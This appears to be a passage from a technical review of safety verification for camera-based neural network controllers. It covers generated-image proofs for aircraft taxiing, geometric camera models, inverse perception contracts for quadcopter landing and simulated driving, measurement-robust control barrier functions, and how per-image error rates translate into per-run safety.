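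The researchers used a flight simulator to collect 10,000 images from a camera on the wing of a Cessna taxiing along a 200-metre stretch of runway. They trained a generative adversarial network on these images, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from the originals. The trained generator takes as input the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as the visibility of the centre-line dashes.

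Connecting the generator to the perception network and the steering rule gives a single function with four inputs, which is small enough for existing verification tools. Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the range of steering angles that any generated image could lead to, then used that range to compute which cells the aircraft could reach next.

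The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions. It was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards. It also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway and pointing within 10° of straight ahead reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

These results hold for every sequence of images that the generator can produce, even if the errors are correlated. In effect, the generator defines a perception contract that permits, for each true state, the estimates that the network derives from generated images. The proof applies to the real aircraft only if each camera image leads to an estimate permitted for the true state.

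Katz and colleagues tested the generator by finding the closest generated image to each of the 10,000 originals. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. This is encouraging, but the generator had been trained on the same images, and two similar images can still lead to different estimates. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because early results showed that extreme values often produced images with visible flaws. They report that this hardly affected the match with the originals, but it did reduce the number of cases the proof had to cover.

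All the images come from one stretch of one simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (Arjomand Bigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) says there was still no established way to model the range of images a real system might encounter.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, later strengthened the proofs by analysing several control steps together, though the proofs still apply only to generated images. This reduces the overestimation that builds up when each step is analysed separately. In one taxiing test with larger cells, analysing two steps together proved that the aircraft was safe 3 seconds into the run, while analysing one step at a time did not.

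## Error bounds proved from camera models or smoothness assumptions

Katz and colleagues' taxiing proof covers every image that their trained generator can produce. Other researchers have proved similar results without a trained generator by assuming that perception errors change gradually as the vehicle moves, or that the camera follows simple geometry. Each of these proofs relies on an assumption about images instead of a conformance rate measured on samples.

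### Errors that change gradually

Suppose a network places a car 10 centimetres too far left in one training image. If the car moves a little, the picture changes a little, and the error probably stays near 10 centimetres. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, turned this expectation into a bound. They assume that, within a radius r of each training state, the error changes by at most S for each unit of distance from that state. Then:

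error ≤ error at the training state + S × distance to the training state

The bound helps only if the car stays near its training data. That depends on the controller, which acts on the same errors that the bound is meant to limit. Li, Yang and colleagues faced a similar circular problem in their flight study. Dean and colleagues resolve it for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control command and a disturbance. For such a system, engineers can calculate G, the furthest that perception errors of size 1 can move the state.

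Let R₀ be the largest error on the training data, and ρ the furthest that the system would stray from the training states with perfect perception. The largest error E and the largest distance D from the data then limit each other:

E ≤ R₀ + S·D

D ≤ ρ + G·E

If S·G is less than 1, combining the two gives D ≤ (ρ + G·R₀) / (1 − S·G). The system stays within the radius r if this is at most r, which rearranges to the paper's condition on the controller:

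G ≤ (1 − ρ/r) / (S + R₀/r)

With invented values of r = 1 metre, ρ = 0.3 metres, R₀ = 0.1 metres and S = 0.2, G can be at most 2.33. A controller with G = 2 keeps the car within 0.83 metres of its training data and the error below 0.27 metres. With G = 3, the formula gives a distance of 1.5 metres, which is outside the 1-metre radius where the smoothness assumption applies, so the argument fails.

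The same two inequalities give E ≤ (R₀ + S·ρ) / (1 − S·G). The paper prints ρ where its derivation gives S·ρ. The printed bound is still valid but looser when S is below 1, and is too small when S is above 1.

If the assumption holds, this proves both conformance and correctness for a contract that permits any estimate within E of the ground truth. But S is estimated from samples. Dean and colleagues sample densely around each training state, take the steepest change in error they observe, and add a margin for the gaps between samples. The margin depends on another constant, assumed to exist, that limits how abruptly the error can change between neighbouring states. Without this assumption, a network that fails in one narrow band of positions, such as where sunlight hits the lens, could pass every test.

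The model also gives each state exactly one image, so it leaves out weather and changing light. Dean and colleagues note that many of their results extend to image noise that shifts the estimate by a limited amount.

The experiments used 64 by 64 pixel images of a blurred white circle and 800 by 600 dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. In both, the object moved like a point mass that can accelerate in any direction, unlike a car. Over 200 simulated runs per setting, controllers that met the condition stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away from it until perception failed. The follow-up *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) also starts from an error bound that holds only inside a region, and designs the controller to keep the system there.

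The condition on G cannot be relaxed in general. For one class of systems, Dean and colleagues construct an error function with slope S that stops the system from settling once G reaches 1/S.

### Cameras described by geometry

A camera viewing a known flat object is much easier to model than one on an open road. In the pinhole model, light from each point of the object travels in a straight line through a single hole onto the sensor, so the object's shape and the camera's position determine which pixels light up.

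*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) applies this model to a runway, reduced to its two edge lines. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends it to any flat object made of polygons. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the scene into parts and works out how each part moves across the image.

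| | Santa Cruz and Shoukry | Santa Cruz and colleagues | Estornell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 16 × 16, black and white | 640 × 480, black and white | Up to 100 × 100, colour |
| Scene | Two runway edge lines | A road sign, or scaled-down runway markings | A cart balancing a pole, a pendulum, a two-link arm |
| Dynamics | Distance, height and pitch of an aircraft | None | Standard simulations of the three devices |
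| Result | Aircraft avoids one unsafe region for 20 steps | Largest error in estimated position and angle | Reachable set over several steps |
| Computing time | 2,000 to 7,000 s per motion model, plus 76 s per region | About 1.5 hours (sign) or 2 days (runway) to draw the test images, at the published speeds | 0.1 to 26 s per set of image bounds |

The landing study models the camera as a neural network whose weights are calculated rather than learned. For each pixel, this network tests whether a runway edge crosses one of the pixel's four sides, which takes 68 neurons per pixel and line, or about 35,000 for the whole image. The researchers joined it to the controller, a second network that turns images directly into pitch commands. The combined network maps the aircraft's state to a command, so existing tools can check it for every state in a region at once.

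Santa Cruz and Shoukry compute how much the command can vary within a region before the aircraft could reach the unsafe states, then check that the network's output never varies by more than that. Their method has no separate estimate, so it has no perception contract in the usual sense.

The verified property is modest. The aircraft must avoid an unsafe region 800 metres along the runway and 200 metres up, with a pitch angle of 1 radian (57°). The proof covers twenty steps of 0.1 seconds, which is only 50 metres of flight at 25 metres per second. The property holds even if the command varies by 1.1 radians per second (63° per second) within a region, which suggests that the unsafe region is easy to avoid. The proof doesn't show that the aircraft touches down on the runway, and the model doesn't include wind or sideways motion.

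Santa Cruz and Shoukry conclude that the network is safe, although their published timings cover at most 600 of the 4,096 regions. At 76 seconds per region, all 4,096 would take about three and a half days. Larger images would require far more computation, since the same construction needs about 42 million neurons at 640 by 480 pixels.

### A certified limit on the estimate

The 2026 study leaves out the control loop and certifies the perception module by itself. Its result has the form of a conformance proof, because it limits how far the estimate can be from the ground truth at every pose (position and orientation) in a stated region. The method has four steps:

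1. Build a geometric model that draws the object as the camera would see it from any pose.
2. Train a network to recover the pose from these drawings.
3. Test the network on a grid of poses 50 millimetres and 5° apart, and record the largest error ε. The grid has 1.6 million poses for the sign and 5.8 million for the runway markings.
4. Add a margin for the poses between grid points.

The resulting bound resembles Dean and colleagues', with tested grid points in place of training data:

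error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁·L₂ + 1) + ε

Here η is the grid step, L₁ limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. The remaining term, δ, is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. For the sign, L₁ = 1, L₂ = 0.165 and δ = 0, which gives 50 × 1.165 + 375, or 434 millimetres. The corresponding angle limit is 21.8°. For the runway markings, the limits are 2,033 millimetres and 31.5°.

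The certified error limits for the runway test are too wide to be useful. In that test the camera is 1.2 to 4 metres away and at most 0.6 metres off centre in each direction. If the errors are straight-line distances, always guessing the middle of this region, without looking at the image, would give errors of at most 1.64 metres and 20°. The network's median error is 128 millimetres, far below its certified limit.

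The certificates also appear to be unsound. The product L₁·L₂ limits how far the estimate can move when the camera moves, and at 0.165, moving the camera by a metre changes the estimate by at most 17 centimetres. But the sign network's median error is only 57 millimetres across a region 90 centimetres wide, so its estimates must move almost as far as the camera does. At least one of the constants must therefore be too low, probably L₁, which the paper sets to 1 without deriving it. Strictly, no finite L₁ works, because a black-and-white pixel flips as soon as an edge crosses it, however little the camera has moved.

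A working estimator needs a product of about 1 or more, which alone would raise the sign's margin from 58 millimetres to at least 100. A sound version could bound how many pixels can flip between neighbouring grid points, but the resulting limit might be much wider.

The value of δ also comes from the grid. Santa Cruz and colleagues found no two grid poses with identical images and set δ to zero, though they explain that poses close enough together must share an image. Setting δ to zero probably matters much less than the choice of L₁.

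An extended version of the bound allows a fixed number of wrong pixels, scattered or clustered. The researchers exclude large obstructions and overall changes in light because these would affect too many pixels. Two checks tested the camera model on samples. In one, the researchers filmed the runway markings with a real event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness, and reported errors within the certified bounds for 12 representative frames out of 1,320. In the other, a comparison with real images of the sign, its corners in the drawings were up to about 3 pixels out of place.

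Even a loose error bound has some value if it holds for every pose. Classical geometric methods reached median errors below 4 millimetres on the sign, but the best of them found no acceptable answer for 14% of the images. The answers from each of the four main methods were sometimes wrong by more than 65° because the sign looks the same after a rotation of 120°. The trained network avoids this ambiguity because the researchers restricted the range of angles in advance.

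### Scenes cut into moving parts

Estornell and colleagues start from a range of states, such as a pendulum angle between 40° and 45°. A pixel that the arm covers at all these angles keeps the arm's colour. A pixel near the arm's edge might show either arm or background, so its value has a range. The method bounds each pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle.

The method bounds the image of each part of the scene separately, then combines the bounds according to which parts hide others. The combined bounds cover every image the controller could receive. Existing tools use them to compute a range of commands and a range of next states, and the calculation repeats from those states. The result contains every reachable state if the scene consists of these parts and they move as described.

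On all three devices, the method gave useful reachable sets several steps ahead. The sets widened with every step and tended to be looser for larger images, most noticeably for the second link of the arm. Estornell and colleagues did not use them to prove a safety property.

The paper acknowledges that formal verification can be overly pessimistic, and that using the method on a real machine would also require a guarantee that the simulation matches reality. A street with parked cars, wet patches and tree shadows has no obvious list of parts, unlike a picture of a pendulum, which is easy to divide into an arm and a background.

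### Learned substitutes for the camera

When a scene is too complicated to describe by hand, researchers can train a network to generate the images, as Katz and colleagues did for taxiing. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tried to make the generated images more faithful and easier to analyse.

Their network, which they call a world model, takes the vehicle's state and one environment parameter, the height of the sun. Unlike the extra inputs to the taxiing aircraft's image generator, this parameter has a direct physical meaning. The proof covers every sun height from 0° to 90°, even if the height changes at every step, so it includes the long periods of bad light that cause problems for models that assume independent errors.

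The main test is automatic emergency braking, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. A perception network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and a trained controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. Akinwande and colleagues divided starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells.

They first simulated thousands of starts in each cell to look for collisions. For the remaining cells, they computed the reachable set forwards from the start and, where that was inconclusive, worked backwards from the collision states. They applied the procedure to a greyscale image generator that Cai, Fan and Bak had already analysed and to their own colour world model.

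| Camera substitute and method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator, Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale generator, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the collisions would happen even with perfect perception. With the published constants, the car can decelerate at no more than 7.9 m/s², so from about 32% of the starting range it would collide even if it braked fully from the first moment.

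The researchers had analysed only three of the undecided colour cells, and they expect the full colour analysis to take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The analysis uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark's, which is harder to bound. The researchers also don't claim that the results hold despite rounding errors in the bounding software.

Proofs of error bounds are slow when they involve images. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes the excess width of the computed reachable sets to the image stage, which adds error at every step.

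Akinwande and colleagues measured the gap between the generated images and the camera but did not bound it. They compared generated images with 2,487 simulated frames that the world model was not trained on. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the colour world model's typical pixel error was 0.118, against 0.191 for an earlier colour generator. Its structural similarity score, where 1 means identical, was 0.82, against 0.49 for the earlier generator. The only complete proof, in which every cell is decided, is for the greyscale generator, which scored 0.45 and so imitates the camera poorly.

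An average over pixels is also the wrong measure for safety, because a drawing could match the camera almost everywhere and miss the few pixels that show a distant obstacle. The researchers compare the distances that the perception network estimates from drawn and simulated images, but they plot only the median and the middle half of the estimates. They write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". Bounding the largest difference between the two sets of estimates would provide such a guarantee, but that would mean proving a conformance condition for the original camera. That camera is itself simulated, and all the colour frames come from one virtual town.

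### The worst case under a given bound

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume a bound on the perception error without modeling the camera, then calculate the most harm that errors within that bound can do.

The method assigns a value V to each state and time. V is the smallest margin from danger during the rest of the run if the errors are always as harmful as possible. At the end of the run, V is simply the current margin. The calculation then works backwards and, at each moment, looks for the permitted error e that pushes the system towards lower values fastest:

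minimise ∇V(x, t) · f(x, g(x + e)) over all permitted e

Here f gives the rate at which the state changes, and g is the controller, which acts on the wrong state, x + e. A starting state is safe if its value is above zero.

In the first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 20 seconds. With the published controller settings, a steady heading error of 1° moves it about 60 centimetres sideways. An offset error of 4 metres and a heading error of 10° would together move it 9.9 metres if both steer it the same way. Each full calculation takes at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor.

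Lin and colleagues set the error limits from test images made in a flight simulator. As they widened the limits to cover more of the observed errors, the aircraft remained provably safe from its starting point up to 99.68% coverage. At 99.7%, the original controller failed the check, but some other controller settings passed. Checking different settings this way is a quick way to find a controller that tolerates a worse camera.

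The method also finds the sequence of errors that causes a failure, which random simulation can easily miss. In a second case study, where a rover drives around obstacles, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every state on a grid and still missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found. In a simplified rover test, the popular verification tool NNV gave danger zones 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as this method's, so it would reject many safe starting states.

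The error limit has to come from outside the method. For the rover, the researchers assume that the position error grows by 10 centimetres in each direction for every second the headlights are off. For the aircraft, the limit comes from samples, as in the fitted landing contract. Lin and colleagues point out that engineers can always widen the limit to contain every error. But a limit wide enough for all the errors in their own test data is already too wide for the original taxiing controller to pass.

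The calculation also needs a grid over all the state variables, which has about a million points for the aircraft's three. Each additional variable would multiply the number of points by about 100, so the method suits only simple vehicle models unless engineers accept approximations.

### Are real images among the modelled ones?

Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that researchers have tested perception models such as Hsieh and colleagues' only on samples, with no formal guarantee that the models match the real perception module. Dean and colleagues add that safety depends on the worst error, which common statistical resampling methods estimate badly, and that some measures of rare losses need billions of samples to guarantee 99.999% reliability. The violations of the fitted landing contract justify this concern.

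Researchers who rely on sampling can answer with Hsieh and colleagues' argument that nobody knows every factor that shapes an image, so any theorem about images applies to a simplified model of them. For example, a pinhole model of two white lines leaves out the sun, so a proof based on it could not have revealed the glare that made the network fail in the fitted landing study.

Researchers who favour models disagree about which kind to use. Estornell and colleagues distrust learned image generators because their accuracy is hard to determine. Akinwande and colleagues reply that the alternatives, including hand-built models of perception, miss much of the variation in real images or are too hard to analyse.

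Once engineers have tested a camera model against real images, they can reuse it for every network they train later, whereas a sampled contract's conformance rate applies to only one network. But a camera model has to match the whole image, which is a much stricter requirement than matching two or three estimated numbers. A truck's shadow can change thousands of pixels while barely changing the estimate of the lane centre. That image satisfies the perception contract but lies outside the camera model, so the proof doesn't cover it.

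For now, geometric models look most promising for standard markings in controlled surroundings, such as runways. On open roads, tests of the real perception module are better evidence, even though they prove less. Engineers could combine the two by proving an error bound for every image that differs from the model's prediction in at most a fixed number of pixels, then measuring the share of real images that meet this condition. None of these studies reports that share, which would again be a rate measured on samples.

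## Contracts used while the system runs

A perception contract starts from the true state, but a car on the road has only its estimate. The remedy is to use the contract backwards. Miao and colleagues define the preimage of a contract M, also called an inverse contract, as

M⁻¹(z) = {x : z is in M(x)}

This is the set of all true states for which the contract permits the estimate z. If perception conforms to the contract, the true state is always in this set, so a command that is safe for every state in the set is safe for the real car.

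The toy car has 1 metre of room on either side, and its controller tolerates errors of up to 0.6 metres in gusts of up to 0.2 metres. Suppose the camera's errors can reach 0.8 metres. M⁻¹(z) then runs from z − 0.8 to z + 0.8. If perception outputs 0.2, the car could be anywhere from 0.6 metres left of the centre to 1 metre right of it, which is the edge of its lane.

The usual command shifts the car left by half the estimate, which here is 0.1 metres. That is not safe for this whole set, because a gust could carry a car at the right edge to 1.1 metres. A shift of 0.2 metres is safe, because it leaves the car 1.0 metres to the right or left in the two worst cases. Choosing a command that is safe for the whole inverse set therefore keeps the car in its lane with a camera that is too poor for the original controller.

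This still depends on conformance. If the car is really 0.9 metres left of centre, outside the set, the supposedly safe shift takes it out of its lane.

### Landing a quadcopter with a learned inverse

Sun and colleagues learned an inverse contract from data and tested it on a real quadcopter. A motion-capture system provides the quadcopter's position, and the quadcopter finds the landing pad with a camera. Standard software locates a printed marker on the pad, so this perception module contains no neural network. Most of the error arises because the camera and the motion-capture system are not synchronised. At 1 metre per second, for example, a lag of 50 milliseconds shifts the estimate by 5 centimetres.

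The inverse contract is a small neural network that takes the quadcopter's state and the estimated pad position and computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true pad position. Training penalises both ellipsoids that miss the pad and large ellipsoids, because a large enough ellipsoid would always contain the pad. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, had built such sets while designing the perception module itself, whereas the quadcopter's network can be added to an existing module.

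Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that the ellipsoid misses. With probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−2Nε²) over the draw of N independent samples,

miss rate ≤ average training loss + (12L/s)·√(m/N) + ε

Here m is the number of parameters in the network, s sets how gently the training penalty rises, and L limits how fast the network's score for a point can change as the network's parameters change. The score is the point's distance from the ellipsoid's centre divided by the ellipsoid's radius in that direction.

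The bound gives no useful guarantee for this quadcopter. The published layer sizes imply about 10,900 parameters, but there were only 5,000 samples, so the middle term is about 18·L/s. The quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid is at most 10 centimetres wide. Moving the centre of such an ellipsoid by 1 centimetre can change a point's score by 0.2, so L is at least 20 per metre. With L that large, the bound exceeds 100% for every choice of s. The samples also came from continuous flights, so they were not independent.

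The tests are better evidence. The researchers flew the quadcopter by hand for about 300 measurements and report that the ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of them. That is one miss in about 526 measurements, so the test was presumably longer than stated. Even if the measurements were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.9% at a 95% confidence level. When the researchers raised the camera's buffer setting from 1 to 5, which made the images older, the miss rate rose almost sixtyfold to 11.05%.

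To land safely, the quadcopter must switch off its motors inside a 10 by 10 by 5 centimetre box on the pad. If the ellipsoid fits inside a box of that size, the quadcopter flies to a point directly above the ellipsoid's centre, level with its top, and switches off its motors. That point is in the box on the pad whenever the ellipsoid contains the pad's true position. If the ellipsoid is too big, the quadcopter flies to the near side of it and measures again.

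The researchers put the pad in ten random places. With the learned contract, all ten landings were safe. When they replaced the contract with a tiny ellipsoid around the estimate, so that the quadcopter always relied on its first measurement, nine of ten landings failed.

That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit requires a learned contract. Since most of the error comes from motion, a rule to hover before measuring might have worked as well.

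The 0.19% also covers all measurements, but the quadcopter lands only on those with small ellipsoids, so their miss rate is the one that matters for landing. Small ellipsoids may be the most likely to miss. If one ellipsoid in 20 were small enough for landing and these included all the misses, their miss rate would be 3.8%.

Training and testing used the same 6 by 6 by 3 metre room and the same marked pad. The pad stayed in one place during training, so the ten landings tested new positions. This is a mild test because the network works with positions relative to the camera. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. A new measurement may be no more accurate than the last, so the quadcopter might never land.

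### Acting on the riskiest state

Miao and colleagues applied the same idea to cruise control in the CARLA simulator, where a car has to keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. LaneNet finds the lane, and the object detector YOLO finds the other vehicle. The two detectors and a depth camera together provide the car's offset, heading and distance to the vehicle ahead.

A Bayesian neural network learns the inverse mapping, from a state estimate to the possible true states. Its weights are probability distributions rather than fixed numbers, so repeated queries with the same estimate give different possible states, which together form the inverse set. The data were about 5,000 pairs of true state and estimate, collected over three hours of driving on three types of road in 20 weather settings.

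At each step, a formula scores every state in the set by how close it is to a collision or to leaving the lane. The system picks the riskiest state and gives the unchanged controller the reading a perfect camera would produce there. If the set includes a state with the vehicle ahead 8 metres away, the car brakes as if the gap were 8 metres, even if the estimate was 12.

The paper proves that this keeps the car safe if perception conforms to the contract. The theorem as stated assumes that the contract also satisfies correctness, in which case the original controller would already be safe and need no correction. The proof never uses that assumption, so it can be removed, which makes the theorem useful.

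A more serious problem is that the proof assumes any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. This is reasonable for the distance to the vehicle ahead, since braking hard enough for a near vehicle is also enough for a distant one. It fails for a lane, which has two edges. In the toy example, the riskiest state is 1 metre right of the centre, and the controller responds by shifting the car 0.5 metres left. A car that was actually 0.6 metres left of the centre would end up 1.1 metres left of it, outside the lane, even without wind.

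The researchers chose the weights in their risk formula by trial to satisfy this assumption, but no formula can satisfy it. A car at the right edge has to steer left and a car at the left edge has to steer right, whichever the formula ranks as riskier. Choosing a command that is safe for the whole set, as in the toy example, would avoid the problem.

### Twelve scenarios that stayed unsafe

The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six weather settings and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception modules, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios and unsafe in the other 45, which had deliberately extreme fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and kept the nine clear ones safe.

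In the 33 rescued scenarios, the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception, though the published times imply a delay of about 2.6% in clear weather too, where the car needed no correction.

In the 12 remaining scenarios, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. Miao and colleagues found moments in the logs when the true state lay outside the inverse set, and they blame the failures on this. Conformance was the only condition they could check in the logs. These runs are the most direct evidence so far of what can happen when it fails. The simulated landings under the fitted contract, by contrast, stayed safe despite violations.

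But the violations may not have caused all 12 failures. On test data from new scenarios, the true state was inside the inverse set only 91.2% of the time, so the rescued runs almost certainly contained violations as well. The outcome also depended heavily on the controller:

| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Still unsafe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit (steers towards a point ahead) | 15 | 9 |
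| Stanley | 15 | 3 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 0 |

All three controllers used the same perception modules and inverse, on the same roads and in the same weather. Some controllers evidently tolerate violations better, or keep the car in states where violations are rarer. The faulty assumption about risk could also explain some of the failures. Comparing the number and size of violations in failed and rescued runs would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't do this.

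### Controllers with a margin for a stated error

A controller can also take an error bound as an input and leave room for it. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, developed a method for this. A control barrier function B(x) measures how far a state is from danger. It is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside. A command u is acceptable if the margin B shrinks no faster than a limit that tightens near the edge:

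a(x) + b(x)·u ≥ −α(B(x))

The left side is the rate at which B changes, partly from the vehicle's own motion, a(x), and partly from the command, b(x)·u. The function α increases with B and is zero at the edge. This condition needs the true state x. The measurement-robust version uses the estimate z and subtracts a margin proportional to the error bound ε:

a(z) + b(z)·u − ε(L_a + L_α + L_b·‖u‖) ≥ −α(B(z))

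The constants L_a, L_b and L_α bound how fast a, b and α(B) change with the state. If the true state is within ε of the estimate, evaluating the original condition at the true state instead of the estimate changes it by at most the subtracted amount. A command that passes the stricter test is therefore safe at the true state. Stronger commands need a larger margin because the estimation error also makes their effect less certain.

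Suppose a robot at position x must stop before a line at 2 metres, its controller sets its speed directly, and α(B) = B. With perfect perception, its speed in metres per second may be at most 2 − x. If perception instead gives an estimated position z with an error of up to 0.4 metres, the limit becomes 2 − z − 0.4. At an estimated position of 1.5 metres, the robot may therefore move at up to 0.1 metres per second instead of 0.5. This is the same limit that perfect perception would give if the true position were 1.9 metres.

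If ε is too large, there may be no command that meets the condition. A suitable command exists at an estimate z only if

ε < max{ ‖b(z)‖ / L_b , (a(z) + α(B(z))) / (L_a + L_α) }

Engineers often penalize small violations of the condition instead of forbidding them, so that the software always returns a command. The guarantee does not strictly hold during a violation.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A perception model trained on 800 images estimated its position and tilt from a fixed camera. The Segway left its safe set under the standard condition but stayed inside when the condition included a margin for an error bound of ε = 0.2. The largest error in the second run was 0.201, slightly above the stated bound, so the theorem does not cover that run.

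Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, criticise the method because its guarantee holds only while the error stays within the bound. They also show that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist even where an ordinary one does. In their alternative, the margin is γ₁‖b‖ + γ₂‖b‖², where the engineer chooses γ₁ and γ₂ without knowing the error. If perception errors change the command by at most d, the system stays in the original safe set when d ≤ γ₁. For larger d, it stays in a bigger set:

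B(x) ≥ α⁻¹(−(d − γ₁)² / (4γ₂))

For the robot approaching the line, γ₁ = 0.3 and γ₂ = 0.1 give the same speed limit as before. If the position error reaches 0.5 metres, the formula limits the overshoot to 10 centimetres past the line. This is more useful than a guarantee that lapses, because an engineer can decide whether 10 centimetres matters. Calculating the overshoot still requires a bound on the error. The guarantee that a suitable command always exists also assumes that commands can be as strong as necessary, but real motors have limits.

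### Tests on real robots

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports the first hardware test of the method. The team drove a real Segway at 1 metre per second towards a wall of boxes, with a camera estimating its position. They set the error bound to 0.4 metres, based on motion-capture data. With the standard controller, the estimated position stayed in the safe set while the real Segway left it. With the margin for estimation error, both stayed in the set. The published comparison shows one run of each controller.

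A fixed error bound suits a short drive in a familiar place, but error models trained indoors or on synthetic images often work poorly outdoors (Cosner, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022). In *Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision*, a four-legged robot updates its error model as it walks, using disagreements between depth measurements instead of ground truth. It has three cameras in a row, and each pair measures depth separately, so at least one measurement is wrong wherever they disagree. Without a margin for error, the robot entered the unsafe area. An error model trained in advance kept it safe but made it overcautious, and updating the model reduced that caution while keeping it safe. The method can't detect errors when all three cameras agree, as with an object reflected in a window.

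*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case for hardware tests. A tracked robot drove around two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. In simulation, where the range of possible errors was fixed, every controller with a margin was safe. On the real robot, the uncertainty changed during the run. A controller that adjusted its margin only to the distance from danger broke the safety limits, while one that also adjusted it to the current uncertainty stayed safe. With no margin, the robot drove off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds.

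The robot's position-tracking software calculated the error bound in that experiment as a 95% confidence range. Even if the software estimates its uncertainty correctly, the true position will be outside that range 5% of the time.

Tests on real robots also reveal errors that nobody thought to simulate, such as the quadcopter's unsynchronised sensors. But there were too few runs to show that any of these systems is reliable. At a 95% confidence level, the failure rate could be as high as 26% after ten safe landings out of ten, and a single safe run rules out only failure rates above 95%. The failures are more informative, since one robot falling off a platform is enough to show that the danger is real.

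## What sampled error rates imply for a whole drive or landing

The safety theorem guarantees that a run, meaning one drive or landing, is safe if every estimate in it lies inside the contract. The chance that a run is safe is therefore at least the chance that all its estimates conform. The landing and lane-keeping studies report the share of individual images whose estimates conform, but not what that share implies for a run. This can be calculated from the published figures, but the result depends on how the errors cluster and where the images came from.

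### From one image to a run

Li and colleagues counted 410 violations in their 30 simulated landings, or about 14 per landing. Each landing involves about 1,000 estimates, so about 98.6% of the estimates conformed. If each estimate has that chance of conforming, independently of the others, the chance that all the estimates in a landing conform is 0.986 to the power 1,000, or about one in a million. The theorem therefore probably covered none of the 30 landings, although all of them were safe.

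The contracts that Astorga and colleagues learned scored 99.9% in safe regions, on 20-second drives with at least 400 estimates each. Even if 99.9% were the conformance rate and not an upper limit on it, the chance of no violation in 400 estimates would be 0.999 to the power 400, or 67%. About a third of these drives would therefore contain a violation, and an hour of driving would contain about 72 violations.

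As in the taxiing studies, errors are unlikely to be independent, but some limits hold without independence. If a share q of all estimates violates the contract and each run has n estimates, the share of runs with at least one violation is between q and nq. It is near q if the violations fill a few runs completely, and it reaches nq if no two of them fall in the same run. The upper limit holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound).

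| | Landing | Lane keeping, 20 s | Lane keeping, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates per run | 1,000 | 400 | 72,000 |
| Share that violate the contract | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Conforming runs if errors are independent | 1 in a million | 67% | Practically none |
| Conforming runs, however errors cluster | 0% to 98.6% | 60% to 99.9% | 0% to 99.9% |

The landing data are thus compatible with almost any share of fully conforming landings. All 410 violations could even have occurred in a single landing. They probably cluster in the landings with the worst light, but Li and colleagues don't report how many occurred in each landing.

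Clustering leaves more runs free of violations, but it makes the other runs more dangerous. Under the landing controller's published settings, 1,000 estimates spread evenly over the approach arrive 0.23 seconds apart. At that rate, a single estimate that is wrong by 10 metres sideways moves the aircraft by about 1.2 metres before the controller brings it back, so an isolated violation is often harmless. Ten such estimates in a row move it by more than 9 metres.

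A less strict proof might allow one or two violations in a row but not three. At the measured rate, about one landing in 400 would contain three in a row if violations were independent. If each violation instead had an even chance of being followed by another, about four landings in five would, even at the same overall rate. To support such a proof, researchers would have to report how long violations last as well as how common they are.

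### How many images would be enough?

Suppose engineers want 99% of 1,000-step runs to conform from start to finish. The union bound guarantees this if at most one estimate in 100,000 violates the contract, however the errors cluster. Assuming the errors are independent raises the limit only to 1.005 in 100,000. The error rate on the simulated landings was about 1,400 times that limit.

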